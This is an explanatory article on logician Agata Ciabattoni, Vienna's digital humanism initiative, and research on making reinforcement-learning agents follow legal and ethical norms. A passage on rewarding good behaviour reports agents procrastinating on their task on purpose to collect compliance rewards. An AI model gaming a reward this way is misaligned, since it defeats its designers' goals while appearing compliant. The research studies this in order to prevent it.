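# Agata Ciabattoni and the digital humanism initiative in Vienna

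## The Vienna Manifesto and the logic of norms

Agata Ciabattoni is a logician at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology. Her TU Wien Informatics profile, *Agata Ciabattoni*, lists her as a full professor and head of the Theory and Logic research unit. Since December 2017 she has also chaired the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms (VCLA) with Stefan Szeider. She came to Vienna from Italy in 2000, planning to stay two years, and has stayed since. TU Wien describes her field as non-classical logics, with uses in AI, legal reasoning and Indian philosophy. These logics are formal systems that go beyond true-or-false reasoning. Much of her recent work is about norms, which are rules about what an agent must, must not or may do and can come from law, ethics or custom.

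### The manifesto and the initiative

Ciabattoni's faculty is also the base of Viennese digital humanism, the view that human values and needs should shape digital technology, and not the reverse. Hannes Werthner, then dean of the faculty, took up the term, which the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin had used in a 2018 book with Nathalie Weidenfeld. On 4 and 5 April 2019 the faculty held a workshop on the subject, with support from the City of Vienna and the Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF). More than 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society came, according to TU Wien's *Summary of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*. Werthner and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, closed the second day with a discussion of a "Vienna Declaration", as listed in TU Wien's *Program overview of the Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism*. The participants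 finished the text online over the following weeks, and TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* is dated May 2019.

The Vienna Manifesto has 32 named authors and more than 1,000 signatories. Ciabattoni isn't one of the 32, but some of them are connected to her. Two of them, Vardi and Magdalena Ortiz, sit on VCLA's boards. Two more came from the WWTF, which later funded Ciabattoni's project AXAIS ("Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems") under its "Digital Humanism" call, according to VCLA's *Call for Nominations*.

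The manifesto opens with a quotation from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web: "The system is failing." (The Digital Humanism Initiative traces the remark to The Guardian of 16 November 2017.) It then lists monopolies on the Web, extremism on social media, filter bubbles, the loss of privacy and the spread of surveillance. These concerns are typical of 2019 and mostly about platforms. The abbreviation "AI" occurs only once, in a principle about university curricula, but the manifesto's more general argument about hidden choices also applies to AI. According to the manifesto, digital technologies incorporate values, economic interests and assumptions, and many of the choices behind them "remain hidden in software programs implementing algorithms that remain invisible". In response, it invokes the Vienna Circle, the philosophers and scientists who made logical analysis their method in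 the 1920s and 1930s, and calls for "critical rational reasoning".

The Vienna Manifesto then lists eleven principles. The one most directly relevant to AI states that decisions "must continue to be made by humans" if they have the potential to "affect individual or collective human rights". It adds that "Automated decision making systems should only support human decision making, not replace it."

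The original manifesto sets a low threshold, since the potential to affect somebody's rights is enough. A later version in plain language, the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* published by TU Wien's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (CAIML), is slightly less strict. It covers decisions that can "seriously affect" rights, with policing, welfare, hiring and healthcare as examples, and requires only that people not leave them "entirely to machines". A welfare office where software sorts the applications and a clerk signs off on the results could more easily claim to meet this wording than the original, although the later version, too, restricts automated systems to support.

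The Vienna Manifesto calls for accountability in both human decisions and software. It states that human decision makers "must be responsible and accountable for their decisions", and it calls for laws, based on "a broad public discourse", to secure "prediction accuracy, fairness and equality, accountability, and transparency of software programs and algorithms". It also states that technical disciplines "must collaborate with social sciences, humanities, and other sciences, breaking disciplinary silos", and that universities, as places where people produce knowledge and cultivate critical thought, "have a special responsibility and have to be aware of that". The manifesto is explicitly a call to action and contains no procedure for checking whether a given system meets these requirements.

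The Digital Humanism Initiative, based at TU Wien, grew out of the manifesto. It has run an online lecture series since 2020 and summer schools since 2022, and it publishes books, according to TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism*. It also takes political positions, and in September 2025 it issued a statement on US attacks on the EU's digital regulation. In August 2026 it held its summer school in Accra, Ghana. CAIML lists both the statement and the Accra school among its activities. Peter Knees and Julia Neidhardt, who helped write the manifesto, have held a UNESCO Chair on digital humanism since 2023. Most recently, four Vienna universities formed a joint company with Knees as designated director, according to WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026).

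### Rules and rewards

How to get a machine to respect a norm depends on the kind of machine, and two kinds of AI matter here.

Symbolic AI works on explicit statements and rules rather than patterns learned from data. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) includes a small example in which a woman has agreed to meet a friend for dinner, but her child has an emergency. The researchers encode the case in answer set programming, a rule-based method in which a solver finds every set of conclusions consistent with the rules. Their program contains a duty to meet the friend, a more important duty to help the child, and a line ruling out doing both. The solver returns a single answer, in which the woman ought to help her child. The reason is visible in the program, where the duty to the child has priority level 3 and the dinner has level 2.

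Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using numerical rewards and penalties. An agent learning the video game Pac-Man starts with more or less random moves, collects points or loses the game, and over many rounds comes to prefer the moves that led to high scores. These preferences are encoded in a large set of numbers. The agent may play very well, but a person can't tell from reading the numbers whether it will follow a given rule. Hatschka and colleagues used such a Pac-Man agent as a test case, adding "ethical" rules stated in logic.

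### A logic of "ought"

Stating rules in logic requires a way to express that something *ought* to happen. Ordinary logic, which deals with what is true or false and what follows from what, has none. Deontic logic is the branch of logic concerned with obligation, prohibition and permission, and its simplest form adds a single symbol, O. If p stands for "the borrower returns the book", then O(p) means "it is obligatory that the borrower returns the book".

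Prohibition and permission can both be defined using O. To forbid something is to make its opposite obligatory, so "p is forbidden" becomes O(not p). Something is permitted, in a thin sense, if it isn't forbidden, so "p is permitted" becomes not O(not p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces definitions of this kind back to William of Ockham in the fourteenth century, and they closely match how logicians treat necessity and possibility. If p is necessary, then its opposite is impossible, and p is possible if its opposite isn't necessary.

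The match breaks down at one point, because whatever is necessarily true is true, but people break rules, so what ought to be so may not be. The step from O(p) to p is therefore invalid, and the usual way of interpreting the symbols shows why. Logicians consider all the ways things could have gone, which they call possible worlds, and pick out the acceptable ones, where everything that ought to be so is so. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable world. Something is permitted if it holds in at least one of them, and forbidden if it holds in none. There must be at least one acceptable world, but the actual world need not be acceptable. If the borrower keeps the book for a year, p is false during that time, but O(p) is still true.

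Ernst Mally published the first formal system of deontic logic in 1926. One of its consequences was that a thing is obligatory if and only if it is the case, so the system could not describe a broken rule. That is a fatal flaw in a logic of norms, since Hatschka and colleagues name the possibility of violation as a main difference between norms and other constraints. Karl Menger, a member of the Vienna Circle, rejected the consequence in 1939, and almost all later deontic logicians have agreed with him, as Philosophy News' *Mally's Deontic Logic* (2026) notes.

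### Duties that begin with a breach

When rules can be broken, there must also be rules for what happens next. A contrary-to-duty obligation applies only once another obligation has been violated, such as an obligation to pay a library fine, apologise or compensate someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a case that seems unproblematic. On Monday Anna promises to help a friend on Friday. They always meet on Saturdays anyway. Here k stands for "Anna keeps her promise", a stands for "Anna apologises on Saturday", and the arrow means "if … then".

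| In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|
| Anna ought to keep her promise. | O(k) |
| It ought to be that if she keeps it, she doesn't apologise. | O(k → not a) |
| If she doesn't keep it, she ought to apologise. | not k → O(a) |
| She doesn't keep it. | not k |

All four sentences can be true together, and the situation they describe is common, but they produce a contradiction in Standard Deontic Logic, the textbook system. In this system, if O(p → q) and O(p) both hold, then so does O(q). Anna ought to keep her promise, and it ought to be that if she keeps it, she does not apologise, so it follows that she ought not to apologise. But she has in fact broken the promise, and in that case she ought to apologise. She therefore both ought and ought not to apologise, which an axiom of the system rules out.

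The philosopher Roderick Chisholm raised this problem in 1963, using the example of a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. The easy solutions all fail. One could rewrite the duty to apologise as O(not k → a), so that both conditional sentences have the same form. This removes the contradiction, but the new formula already follows from O(k) alone. Anna keeps her promise in every acceptable world, so any sentence beginning "if she doesn't keep it" is automatically true there. By the same reasoning, it ought to be that if she breaks her promise, she sets fire to her friend's house. One could instead rewrite the other conditional as k → O(not a). But in ordinary logic, an "if" sentence with a false first half counts as true, so this one follows from the fact that Anna broke her promise.

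One could instead drop the axiom against conflicts. The two clashing duties then remain, and in the standard family of systems a single clash makes everything obligatory. If a and its opposite are both obligatory, so is their conjunction, which is a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. A subtler problem, which logicians call the pragmatic oddity, is that the same four formulas imply that Anna ought to keep her promise *and* apologise for not keeping it.

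Most logicians conclude that "if p, then q is obligatory" needs its own notation, O(q | p), which they can't define from O and an ordinary "if". One common reading uses a ranking of possible worlds from better to worse. O(q | p) is true if, among the worlds where p holds, q holds in all the best ones. In the best worlds of all, Anna keeps her promise and has nothing to apologise for. This is consistent with her apologising in the best of the worlds where she breaks it.

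They don't settle what Anna should do on Saturday. One option is to treat the duty to apologise as an ordinary duty once the promise is broken, but always allowing that step has troubling results. James Forrester's example from 1984 is the rule that if a man kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently. The mere fact that he is going to kill her would then give him a duty to do it gently, although he could still refrain. (Ciabattoni and four co-authors traced this puzzle in Sanskrit philosophy in 2021.) A common compromise allows the step only when the breach is settled and nobody can undo it. That seems right for Anna, because Friday is over by then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the restriction helps but doesn't treat it as a complete solution, and there is still no single accepted logic for these cases.

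Hatschka and colleagues take a more practical approach. Their test case is a holiday cottage that must not have a fence. If it does have one, the fence must be white, and a cottage by the sea is exempt from the ban. Standard Deontic Logic fails here even sooner than it does with the promise. In that system, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, and a white fence is a fence, so the duty to have a white fence becomes a duty to have a fence. Writing "a fence is allowed if it is white" does not solve the problem, because it treats the white fence as an exception to the ban. A white fence is still undesirable, though better than a fence of another colour.

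So the researchers stopped trying to reproduce the standard logic in full and attached penalties to the rules. The solver may break a rule, but it looks for the answer with the lowest penalty, and breaking a more important rule carries a higher one. A contrary-to-duty obligation becomes a penalty on any answer in which the agent has failed in the original duty and the repair duty doesn't arise. This works in the fence example, where the solver derives no duty to have a white fence if it is by the sea. A drawback is that once the fence stands, the answer no longer lists it as forbidden, and the penalty is the only trace of the breach. This happens because the researchers accept only answers in which the agent does everything listed as obligatory and nothing listed as forbidden.

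## Ciabattoni's part in the initiative: funding, events and teaching materials

There is solid evidence that Ciabattoni has done research funded under the name of digital humanism. There is only thin evidence that she has spoken at or organised the movement's events, written its teaching material, or personally endorsed it. Her research doesn't by itself show that she endorses it, because a logician can work on ranked rules and penalties without holding any view about digital humanism.

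### The Digital Humanism grant

The WWTF has been involved in Viennese digital humanism from the start. It traces the movement to the manifesto and to its own 2019 study, and opened its first large call on the subject in 2020. AXAIS came out of the later "Digital Humanism" call, part of the fund's 2023 programme for information and communication technology. The call offered grants of €300,000 to €600,000 for projects of two to four years. Each team needed two or three lead researchers, from both computing and the social sciences or humanities, and the coordinator had to work in Vienna.

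In its call document, the WWTF asked for mixed teams and for projects that "strongly reflect the ideas and principles of Digital Humanism". Applicants had to show that their research mattered to democratic societies and human values. They could develop new software, but only to help answer more basic questions. The jury was to reject proposals that did not fit the theme, however good the science. It would then judge the rest mainly on scientific quality and interdisciplinarity, but also on whether they advanced digital humanism. The eligibility rules covered applicants' workplaces and track records, but did not require anyone to sign the manifesto or to have worked with the initiative.

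The WWTF received 60 short proposals and 21 full ones and funded six projects, according to its *Informations- und Kommunikationstechnologie 2023*. The jury that chose AXAIS in June 2024 had seven members, all from outside Austria. Three of them (Edward Lee of UC Berkeley, Michael Veale of University College London and Sally Wyatt of Maastricht University) also appear in the initiative's own list of speakers, panellists and moderators.

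AXAIS received €594,956, the largest of the six grants by eight euros. TU Wien leads two of the six projects, AXAIS and Jan Maly's project on the voting algorithms that cities use when residents decide how to spend part of the budget. One version of TU Wien Informatics' *WWTF Funding Firework!* announces these two projects, with over €1.1 million in funding, while another announces three, with over €1.5 million. Julia Neidhardt of TU Wien works on the third project, which is about digitisation and linguistic diversity, but the WWTF names Andreas Baumann of the University of Vienna as its leader.

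AXAIS runs from 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2028, the full four years that the call allowed. Ciabattoni's partners are John Horty of the University of Maryland, who brings philosophy and legal reasoning, and Cristinel Mateis of the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology, who brings AI. They want to turn large bodies of written rules, such as traffic codes, into a form that a machine can apply and explain. The WWTF's *Acquiring and explaining norms for AI systems* breaks the project down by discipline: 50% artificial intelligence, 35% mathematical logic, 10% legal theory and 5% philosophy of law. If logic counts as a technical subject, only 15% of the project lies outside the technical disciplines. AXAIS is clearly a computing project with some law and philosophy in it, which the call permitted where the topic justified giving one side the larger role.

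The WWTF also required doctoral students and supervisors in the winning projects to join a new doctoral college, unless they had a good reason not to. TU Wien, the University of Vienna and WU Vienna launched the college in October 2024, and it has about €1.8 million in funding until September 2029, according to the WWTF's *Vienna Doctoral College on Digital Humanism*. It runs shared courses and events, and the fund promised not to try to influence the projects' research. Ciabattoni has therefore probably joined the college as a supervisor through AXAIS. That would be a real tie to digital humanism, although it would have been a condition of the grant.

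### Lectures and public events

No lecture, panel appearance or textbook chapter by Ciabattoni for the initiative has been found. Her name isn't in TU Wien DIGHUM's *Archive and Resources*, which covers the initiative's lecture series from June 2020 to June 2026 (DIGHUM is the initiative's short name). It is also missing from TU Wien DIGHUM's *Speakers, Panelists and Moderators*, its events programme for September 2025 to November 2026, and the line-ups of the 2023, 2024 and 2026 summer schools.

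The initiative does have room for logicians. Stefan Szeider, who chairs VCLA with Ciabattoni, lectured in the series in March 2026 on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Reinhard Pichler, whom VCLA's *Annual report 2022 2023* (2024) lists as an executive board member, is on the list of speakers and moderators. TU Wien DIGHUM's *Speakers* includes Magdalena Ortiz among the lecturers for the 2025 summer school, and that year's timetable included a talk called "Can We Reclaim AI Through Knowledge and Reasoning?"

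Ciabattoni comes closer to the initiative through the Logic Lounge, a series of public conversations about logic and AI. VCLA organised the Vienna events of 2023 and 2024, and TU Wien Informatics filed both under "Digital Humanism" as well as VCLA. The faculty uses that label to sort its events, so it does not show that the initiative planned them. Other people spoke at the events, the radio journalist Sarah Kriesche moderated both, and VCLA's reports don't mention Ciabattoni in any role. At most, as VCLA's co-chair, she helped to run the body that hosted them. The series is also older than the initiative. According to VCLA's *LogicLounge*, Helmut Veith of TU Wien and Oliver Lehmann of IST Austria started it after a run of similar talks at a logic conference in 2014, five years before the manifesto.

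The conversations were largely about the kind of AI Ciabattoni works on. On 6 June 2023 Bart Selman and Carla Gomes, computer scientists at Cornell University, discussed ChatGPT in a Viennese café. Selman was impressed that commonsense reasoning had suddenly begun to work, and was sceptical when someone asked what role remained for logic in AI. Gomes was much keener on logic. In VCLA's *LogicLounge 2023* (2023) she urges the audience to keep working on it, "because this is what is missing from the current system".

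A year later Georg Gottlob, who sits on VCLA's external advisory board, gave an example of what might be missing. After moving to Oxford, Gottlob applied for a credit card and got a very low limit. Payment reminders for the previous tenant kept arriving at the house, and Gottlob suspected that the rating agency's AI had based the new tenant's rating on the old one's debts. If so, the system lacked the common knowledge that one tenant usually moves out when the next moves in. Gottlob argued that machine learning needs to be combined with symbolic AI so that a system can also use what people already know. VCLA's *LogicLounge 2024 with Georg Gottlob* (2024) gives the example of poisonous berries, which people can learn to avoid without eating them.

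In its write-up *LogicLounge2024 with Georg Gottlob* (2024), TU Wien Informatics asks, "Who decides which rules are used?" and then, "And who decides who decides?" Ciabattoni had partly answered these questions in November 2023, in an interview with the Austrian newspaper Kurier about the TAIGER project. She explained that TAIGER develops ways to make AI agents follow norms but takes no position on which norms they should follow. "This delicate question should be tackled by ethicists, lawyers, philosophers and practitioners," she said in Kurier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

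The initiative has spent a good deal of time on that question, including several sessions at its 2026 summer school, listed in TU Wien DIGHUM's *Program*. In a common way of training language models, many people rate the answers and developers use the ratings to adjust the model. This amounts to a kind of vote, and Edith Elkind asked whether voting theory could improve it. Martin Lackner argued that the public could have a say at many stages in the making of an AI system, although a few people currently make the decisions at most of them. Kees van Berkel taught methods for checking AI models against ethical principles, since developers often discover the problems only after launch. Ciabattoni's research would have fitted easily into this programme, as it covers how to get a machine to follow norms, the step between choosing them and auditing the result.

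On its page about digital humanism, TU Wien Informatics lists the Kurier interview with Ciabattoni as media coverage of "our experts". The same list includes a colleague's research prize and the opening of a computing lab for children, so being on it is weak evidence of a connection to digital humanism. In the interview Ciabattoni talks about self-driving cars, care robots and a chess robot that broke its opponent's finger, but doesn't mention digital humanism. She also appeared at a press conference on the state of AI in Austria in June 2023, which VCLA attributes to the Austrian Society for Artificial Intelligence, not the initiative.

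### Symbolic AI in the initiative's teaching

The initiative's most widely read teaching material is the open-access textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024), which had reached one million downloads by March 2026. A second textbook, *Digitalisierung und wir*, followed in German in 2024 and in English, as *Digitalization and Us*, in 2025. Two of Ciabattoni's TU Wien colleagues, Clemens Heitzinger and Stefan Woltran, wrote the first book's chapter on AI, where one would most expect to find her field.

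Woltran also introduced symbolic AI to students on the opening afternoon of the 2023 summer school. According to the abstract in TU Wien DIGHUM's *Program*, the session would give an overview of the main methods and then concentrate on one severe limitation, "combinatorial explosion". A symbolic system often works by searching through possible solutions, and their number grows very fast. Trying every combination one by one soon becomes impractical, since 20 yes-or-no choices give about a million combinations and 40 give about a trillion.

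Woltran answered that better algorithms can make the problem manageable enough for industrial use. One basic technique is to rule out combinations early. If a solver has 40 choices to make and finds that its first two already break a rule, it can discard every combination that begins with those two, about 275 billion, without checking them. The worst cases remain hard, but many practical problems have enough structure for such shortcuts to work. The same problem affects the solver that Hatschka and colleagues used for the holiday cottage, because every additional norm or fact can add to the combinations it must consider.

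In the lecture, Woltran also compared symbolic AI with machine learning and argued that many fields need both. Gottlob took the same view at the Logic Lounge, and so does Ciabattoni, who told Kurier that joining deontic logic to reinforcement learning would "combine the best of both worlds". Her TU Wien page lists Bilateral Artificial Intelligence, a large Austrian research cluster that aims to bring the two kinds of AI together, among her current projects. But Woltran presented symbolic AI as a way to solve hard problems, with no mention of norms or ethics in the abstract. A student could have left thinking of logic as a tool for industry, without learning that it might also help a machine behave well.

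Two days later, there were lectures on ethics that were relevant to Ciabattoni's work, though they did not cover logic-based norms. Viola Schiaffonati discussed the "moralization" of technology, which means deliberately designing it to shape how people act and decide. This approach has attractions, but it can also threaten people's autonomy and hide the designers' choices. An agent with built-in norms could raise the same worries, even if each norm is perfectly clear to the person who wrote it.

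Edward Lee, who later sat on the jury that chose AXAIS, argued that an explanation is ideally a record of the steps that led to a decision. A neural network, the kind of learned system behind most current AI, doesn't reach its decisions by such steps, so examining its workings reveals little that a person would accept as a reason. If society demands reasons anyway, Lee argued, engineers will build systems that are very good at inventing them afterwards. Such a system could produce a convincing rationalisation for any decision, and people would find it very hard to refute.

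This is a serious objection to much of what is called explainable AI, but it applies less to a rule-based solver, whose rules can be inspected. Lee's lecture therefore provides a better justification for AXAIS than anything in Woltran's, provided that the explanations come from the rules that produced the decision.

### Signatures

TU Wien DIGHUM's *Supporters* reports that 1,269 people have signed the Vienna Manifesto, but it names only the ten most recent. Ciabattoni isn't one of them, so she may or may not have signed. The page also lists TU Wien and its Faculty of Informatics as institutional supporters, which doesn't mean that every professor there supports the manifesto.

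Jan Maly, the other TU Wien winner in the 2023 call, endorses digital humanism more clearly than Ciabattoni does. TU Wien Informatics begins its description of his project with the Vienna Manifesto and its call for technology that promotes democracy and participation. In the WU interview *Our goal is to grow a community of digital humanists*, Maly calls digital humanism inspiring and "an optimistic approach". The public descriptions of AXAIS don't cite the manifesto, but any supporter of it could accept their argument: AI now affects what people buy, the jobs they get and the care of children and the elderly, so it has to respect the norms of the society around it. Ciabattoni's own page lists "Digital Humanism" beside AXAIS as the name of the call that funded it.

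## How written norms are made to bind a learning agent

A traffic code may tell drivers to stop when there are pedestrians at a crossing. For a self-driving car to obey that rule, somebody has to translate it into a formula, and the formula has to change what the car does. AXAIS is about the translation, while Ciabattoni's earlier WWTF project, TAIGER ("Training and Guiding AI Agents with Ethical Rules"), is about the car's behaviour. Nearly all the results so far come from TAIGER.

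### From a traffic code to a formula

The pedestrian rule is easy to write by hand as O(stop | pedestrian), in the notation for conditional duties. A whole traffic code is much harder, and the AXAIS team considers encoding such material by hand impractical. According to the WWTF's project description, learning the rules from data instead would bring back the opacity of learned systems and make decisions harder to justify.

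The team therefore wants to combine large language models, logic and legal reasoning. The description doesn't specify what each would do, but presumably the language models would read the text and logic would supply formulas with a clear meaning. Legal reasoning would help where the text doesn't settle a case. Courts in common-law countries build up rules from decisions in individual cases, and the team hopes to derive complex norms from simple decisions in a similar way. As a hypothetical example, suppose the code doesn't specify whether someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. If a court has ruled that a driver should have stopped for such a person, the system could widen the rule's condition and cite the ruling when it explains why the car stopped.

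This is still a plan. TU Wien's repository lists a July 2024 talk by Ciabattoni under the project's title, at a Florence workshop on computational law for autonomous cars, but AXAIS did not begin until five months later. No known paper from the two years since then credits the AXAIS grant. In the experiments described below, researchers wrote the formulas themselves.

The closest thing to a worked traffic rule is in a TAIGER paper, *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026). Its example is a car that should move right when an emergency vehicle comes up behind it, but not if there is a cyclist on that side. The car may not know whether there is one. "If there is a cyclist" could then mean "if the car believes there is a cyclist" or "if the car can't rule one out", and these are different formulas. If the car is merely unsure, only the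 second forbids the move.

The researchers also show how to choose when norms conflict. They give a weight of 1 to the duty to make way and 2 to the ban on moving towards a cyclist, and assume the worst about anything the car doesn't know. Moving right could then violate the norm with weight 2, while staying put violates the one with weight 1, so the car stays where it is. If there was no cyclist, it should have moved. The best choice given the car's beliefs is also the best choice in fact if the norms refer only to what the car believes and its beliefs are accurate. Under those conditions, an existing kind of solver can find the answer, but Engesser and Ciabattoni haven't yet implemented this.

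### Why rewarding good behaviour fails

TAIGER has €799,570 in funding and runs from May 2023 to January 2028. Ciabattoni leads it, with Thomas Eiter and Ezio Bartocci of TU Wien as partners. According to the WWTF's *Training and Guiding AI Agents with Ethical Rules*, the three want agents that can handle contradictory norms and situations where no lawful option exists, without straying too far from the best behaviour the agents have learned.

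Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards, so the obvious way to make it follow norms is to reward it for doing so. In TU Wien's *AI learns to obey laws*, Ciabattoni says that this works well for safety constraints but not for conditional norms, which have the form "do A under condition B". If the agent finds an easy way to earn the reward, she explains, it "might delay finishing its actual job on purpose" to collect more points.

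As with Anna's promise, the trouble is that an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. "If there are pedestrians, the car stops" is therefore true on an empty road, so a car that earns a point each time the rule holds may score highest by never reaching its destination. Ciabattoni and her co-author Emery Neufeld call this "procrastination" in AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025). They had found scenarios in which an agent either ignores the norms or procrastinates, whatever the size of the rewards, so tuning the rewards better would not have helped.

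Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, used penalties instead. They adapted the restraining bolt, a 2019 technique by Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*. The original technique attaches a reward to each rule, while the version for norms attaches a penalty to each formula describing a violation. For the crossing, the formula is "eventually (pedestrian and not stop)", which is true if at some point there is a pedestrian and the car doesn't stop. The agent now gets neither a reward nor a penalty when the road is empty. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed obligations as rules whose violation brings a sanction.

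The formulas can also express deadlines, such as "reach the market before sunset". Software converts each formula into a small state machine that tracks the relevant history, for example that the agent has left home and hasn't yet reached the market. The agent receives this history along with the rest of its information about its situation. The machine resets after a violation, so a second violation brings another penalty.

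Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another norm has been broken, are easy to include. In AIhub's example, a driver must keep 10 metres from the cars in front and behind, and must slow down to make more room in front if the car behind comes too close. Each norm has its own penalty. A driver who breaks both is penalised more than one who breaks only the first, so slowing down still makes sense after the first breach.

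In 2024 the researchers still had to find the right size for the penalties by trial and error, which became unwieldy when norms conflicted. They also had to retrain the agent whenever the norms changed, and couldn't guarantee that the best-scoring behaviour would minimise violations.

### Ranking the norms and computing the penalties

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan addressed these problems with ordered normative restraining bolts in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*. The method uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) to treat each norm as a separate objective, and the designer ranks the norms without choosing any numbers. The paper won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI 2025, a major AI conference.

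Formally, an ordered normative restraining bolt consists of three things, written ⟨L, {φ₁, …, φₙ}, >⟩. L is a labelling function, which lists the relevant facts in each situation, such as "pedestrian". Each φ is a formula for the violation of one norm, and > ranks these formulas by importance. The penalties r₁, …, rₙ aren't part of the definition because an algorithm computes them. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. If R is the reward that a policy can expect from the agent's ordinary task, and Vᵢ is the number of times it can expect to break norm i, the agent learns to maximise

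R − r₁V₁ − r₂V₂ − … − rₙVₙ.

Later rewards and violations may count for less than earlier ones, as is usual in reinforcement learning.

The researchers aim for what they call a prioritized compliance policy. Such a policy has the fewest expected violations of the most important norm. Among the policies that tie on that norm, it has the fewest expected violations of the next one, and so on down the ranking. The paper proves that with the computed penalties, any policy that maximises the sum is a prioritized compliance policy. If the norms never conflict, the best policy minimises violations of each one. This is a strong guarantee, but it applies only to an agent that has learned an optimal policy, and the minimum number of violations may not be zero.

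In an invented example of how penalties are set, a fast route earns 10 and breaks a minor norm once, while a lawful route earns 7. Any penalty above 3 makes the lawful route better, so the example uses 4.

Elsewhere on the map, every route breaks a norm. One earns 9 and breaks a major norm once, and the other earns 7 and breaks the minor norm twice. With a minor penalty of 4, the second route scores 7 − 2 × 4 = −1. The first scores 9 minus the major penalty, so the major penalty must exceed 10 for the agent to prefer the second. A major penalty of 6 would be larger than the minor penalty, but the first route would still score 3, and the agent would break the more important norm.

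The penalties don't have to be this high. If the minor penalty were just above 3, a major penalty a little over 8 would be enough. Neufeld and colleagues' algorithm also looks for the smallest sufficient penalties. It first uses convex hull value iteration to find every policy that would be best under some set of penalties. It then uses linear programming, a standard way of optimising under constraints, to find the lowest total penalty that makes the right policy the best one.

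The penalty a norm needs depends on how much reward the agent can earn by breaking it, as well as on the norm's rank. If the route that breaks the major norm earned 1 instead of 9, any major penalty above 2 would be enough, so the more important norm could have a smaller penalty than the minor norm's 4.

Keeping the norms separate also makes them easier to change. During training, the agent learns a separate estimate for each norm of how many violations each action will lead to. The designer can then suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero and restore it by putting the weight back. The linear program may need to run again, but the first step, which takes much more computation, doesn't. Ciabattoni told TU Wien that "the training does not have to start all over again" when norms change. This is true of norms the agent has already learned, but a new norm would still require learning. She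 also said that users can change the norms' relative importance after training, but the paper's experiments don't test this.

### The travelling merchant

The experiments take place on a small grid where a merchant collects wood and ore and sells them at a market. When bandits attack in dangerous areas, the merchant can fight, hand over the goods or try to escape, though escape always fails in these tests.

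In the first test, the merchant's most important norm is to reach the market before sunset, and the second is to stay out of dangerous areas. The only way to the market crosses a dangerous area. An agent with only the second norm circles near home until time runs out. With both norms, the agent follows their ranking by crossing the area it cannot avoid and then staying out of another, even though the route through that one offers more resources.

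The computed penalty was 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering danger, even though meeting the deadline was the more important norm. This is probably because the merchant already earns money at the market and so needs less incentive to go there.

The second test adds a contrary-to-duty obligation to hand over the goods if bandits attack in a dangerous area. The researchers made the agent head for the market so that it couldn't just stay near home. The agent handed over its goods in the first dangerous area, which it couldn't avoid, and stayed out of the second. The penalties were 2.9 for entering a dangerous area and 67.7 for refusing to hand over the goods.

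In the third test, the merchant was not allowed to take wood, but after 15 steps an exception let it take some if it had none. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the exception applied, and then took no more. The penalty was 88.1, and the exception cancelled it with a bonus of the same size.

In these three simple tests, the method worked as proved after 5,000 to 10,000 rounds of training. The researchers didn't compare it with any other method, and it needs a lot of time and memory. Finding the two penalties in the first test took about two and a half hours and just under 256 GB of memory. In the worst case, the number of policies to consider grows exponentially with the number of situations, and every added norm multiplies the situations. The agent also stores its estimates in a table with an entry for every situation and action, which the researchers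 admit is unsuitable for complex environments. They say the major next step is to extend the method to deep learning, with a neural network replacing the table.

### Penalties for a neural network

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) took that step in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, again with TAIGER funding but without Ciabattoni as an author. They could no longer compute the penalties exactly, so they searched for good ones, with 100 trials for each set of norms. The search lacks the formal guarantee of the 2025 method, although it found the same policy when they tried it on the merchant.

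Neufeld and colleagues also dropped the strict ranking, for a reason that applies well beyond games. Suppose a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. Because every trip carries some risk of a collision and staying in the garage carries none, a strict ranking would keep the car there forever, however small the risk and however much its owner wants to go somewhere. They instead allow slightly more violations of an important norm if this greatly reduces violations of a lesser one.

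They tested this in Pac-Man, where the player can earn 200 points by eating a ghost after swallowing a "power pellet". A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and a "vegetarian" version permits eating the blue one. Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. With the vegan norm, they ate fewer than 0.01. The average score of agents trained with DQN, a standard deep-learning method, fell from 1,490 to 869, but their win rate rose from 84% to 93%.

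A harder test combined the vegan norm with a more important duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. Agents trained with PPO, another standard method, violated this duty in under 4% of games and ate an average of 1.03 ghosts, close to the one required. The DQN agents violated it in 41% of games and won only 18%. Both groups had the same norms, so stating norms in clear formulas does not ensure that agents will learn to follow them with every training method. When the agents had to learn from screen images, training failed altogether for the conflicting norms. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between missing the chance to eat a ghost and receiving the penalty.

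### Learning from a solver's plans

TAIGER has also produced a different way of using norms, based on planning. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter start with an agent that has already learned its task. They use answer set programming to find a "policy fix", a plan that obeys the norms while changing the agent's decisions as little as possible. Without this method, designers might have to retrain the agent when new norms appear after training.

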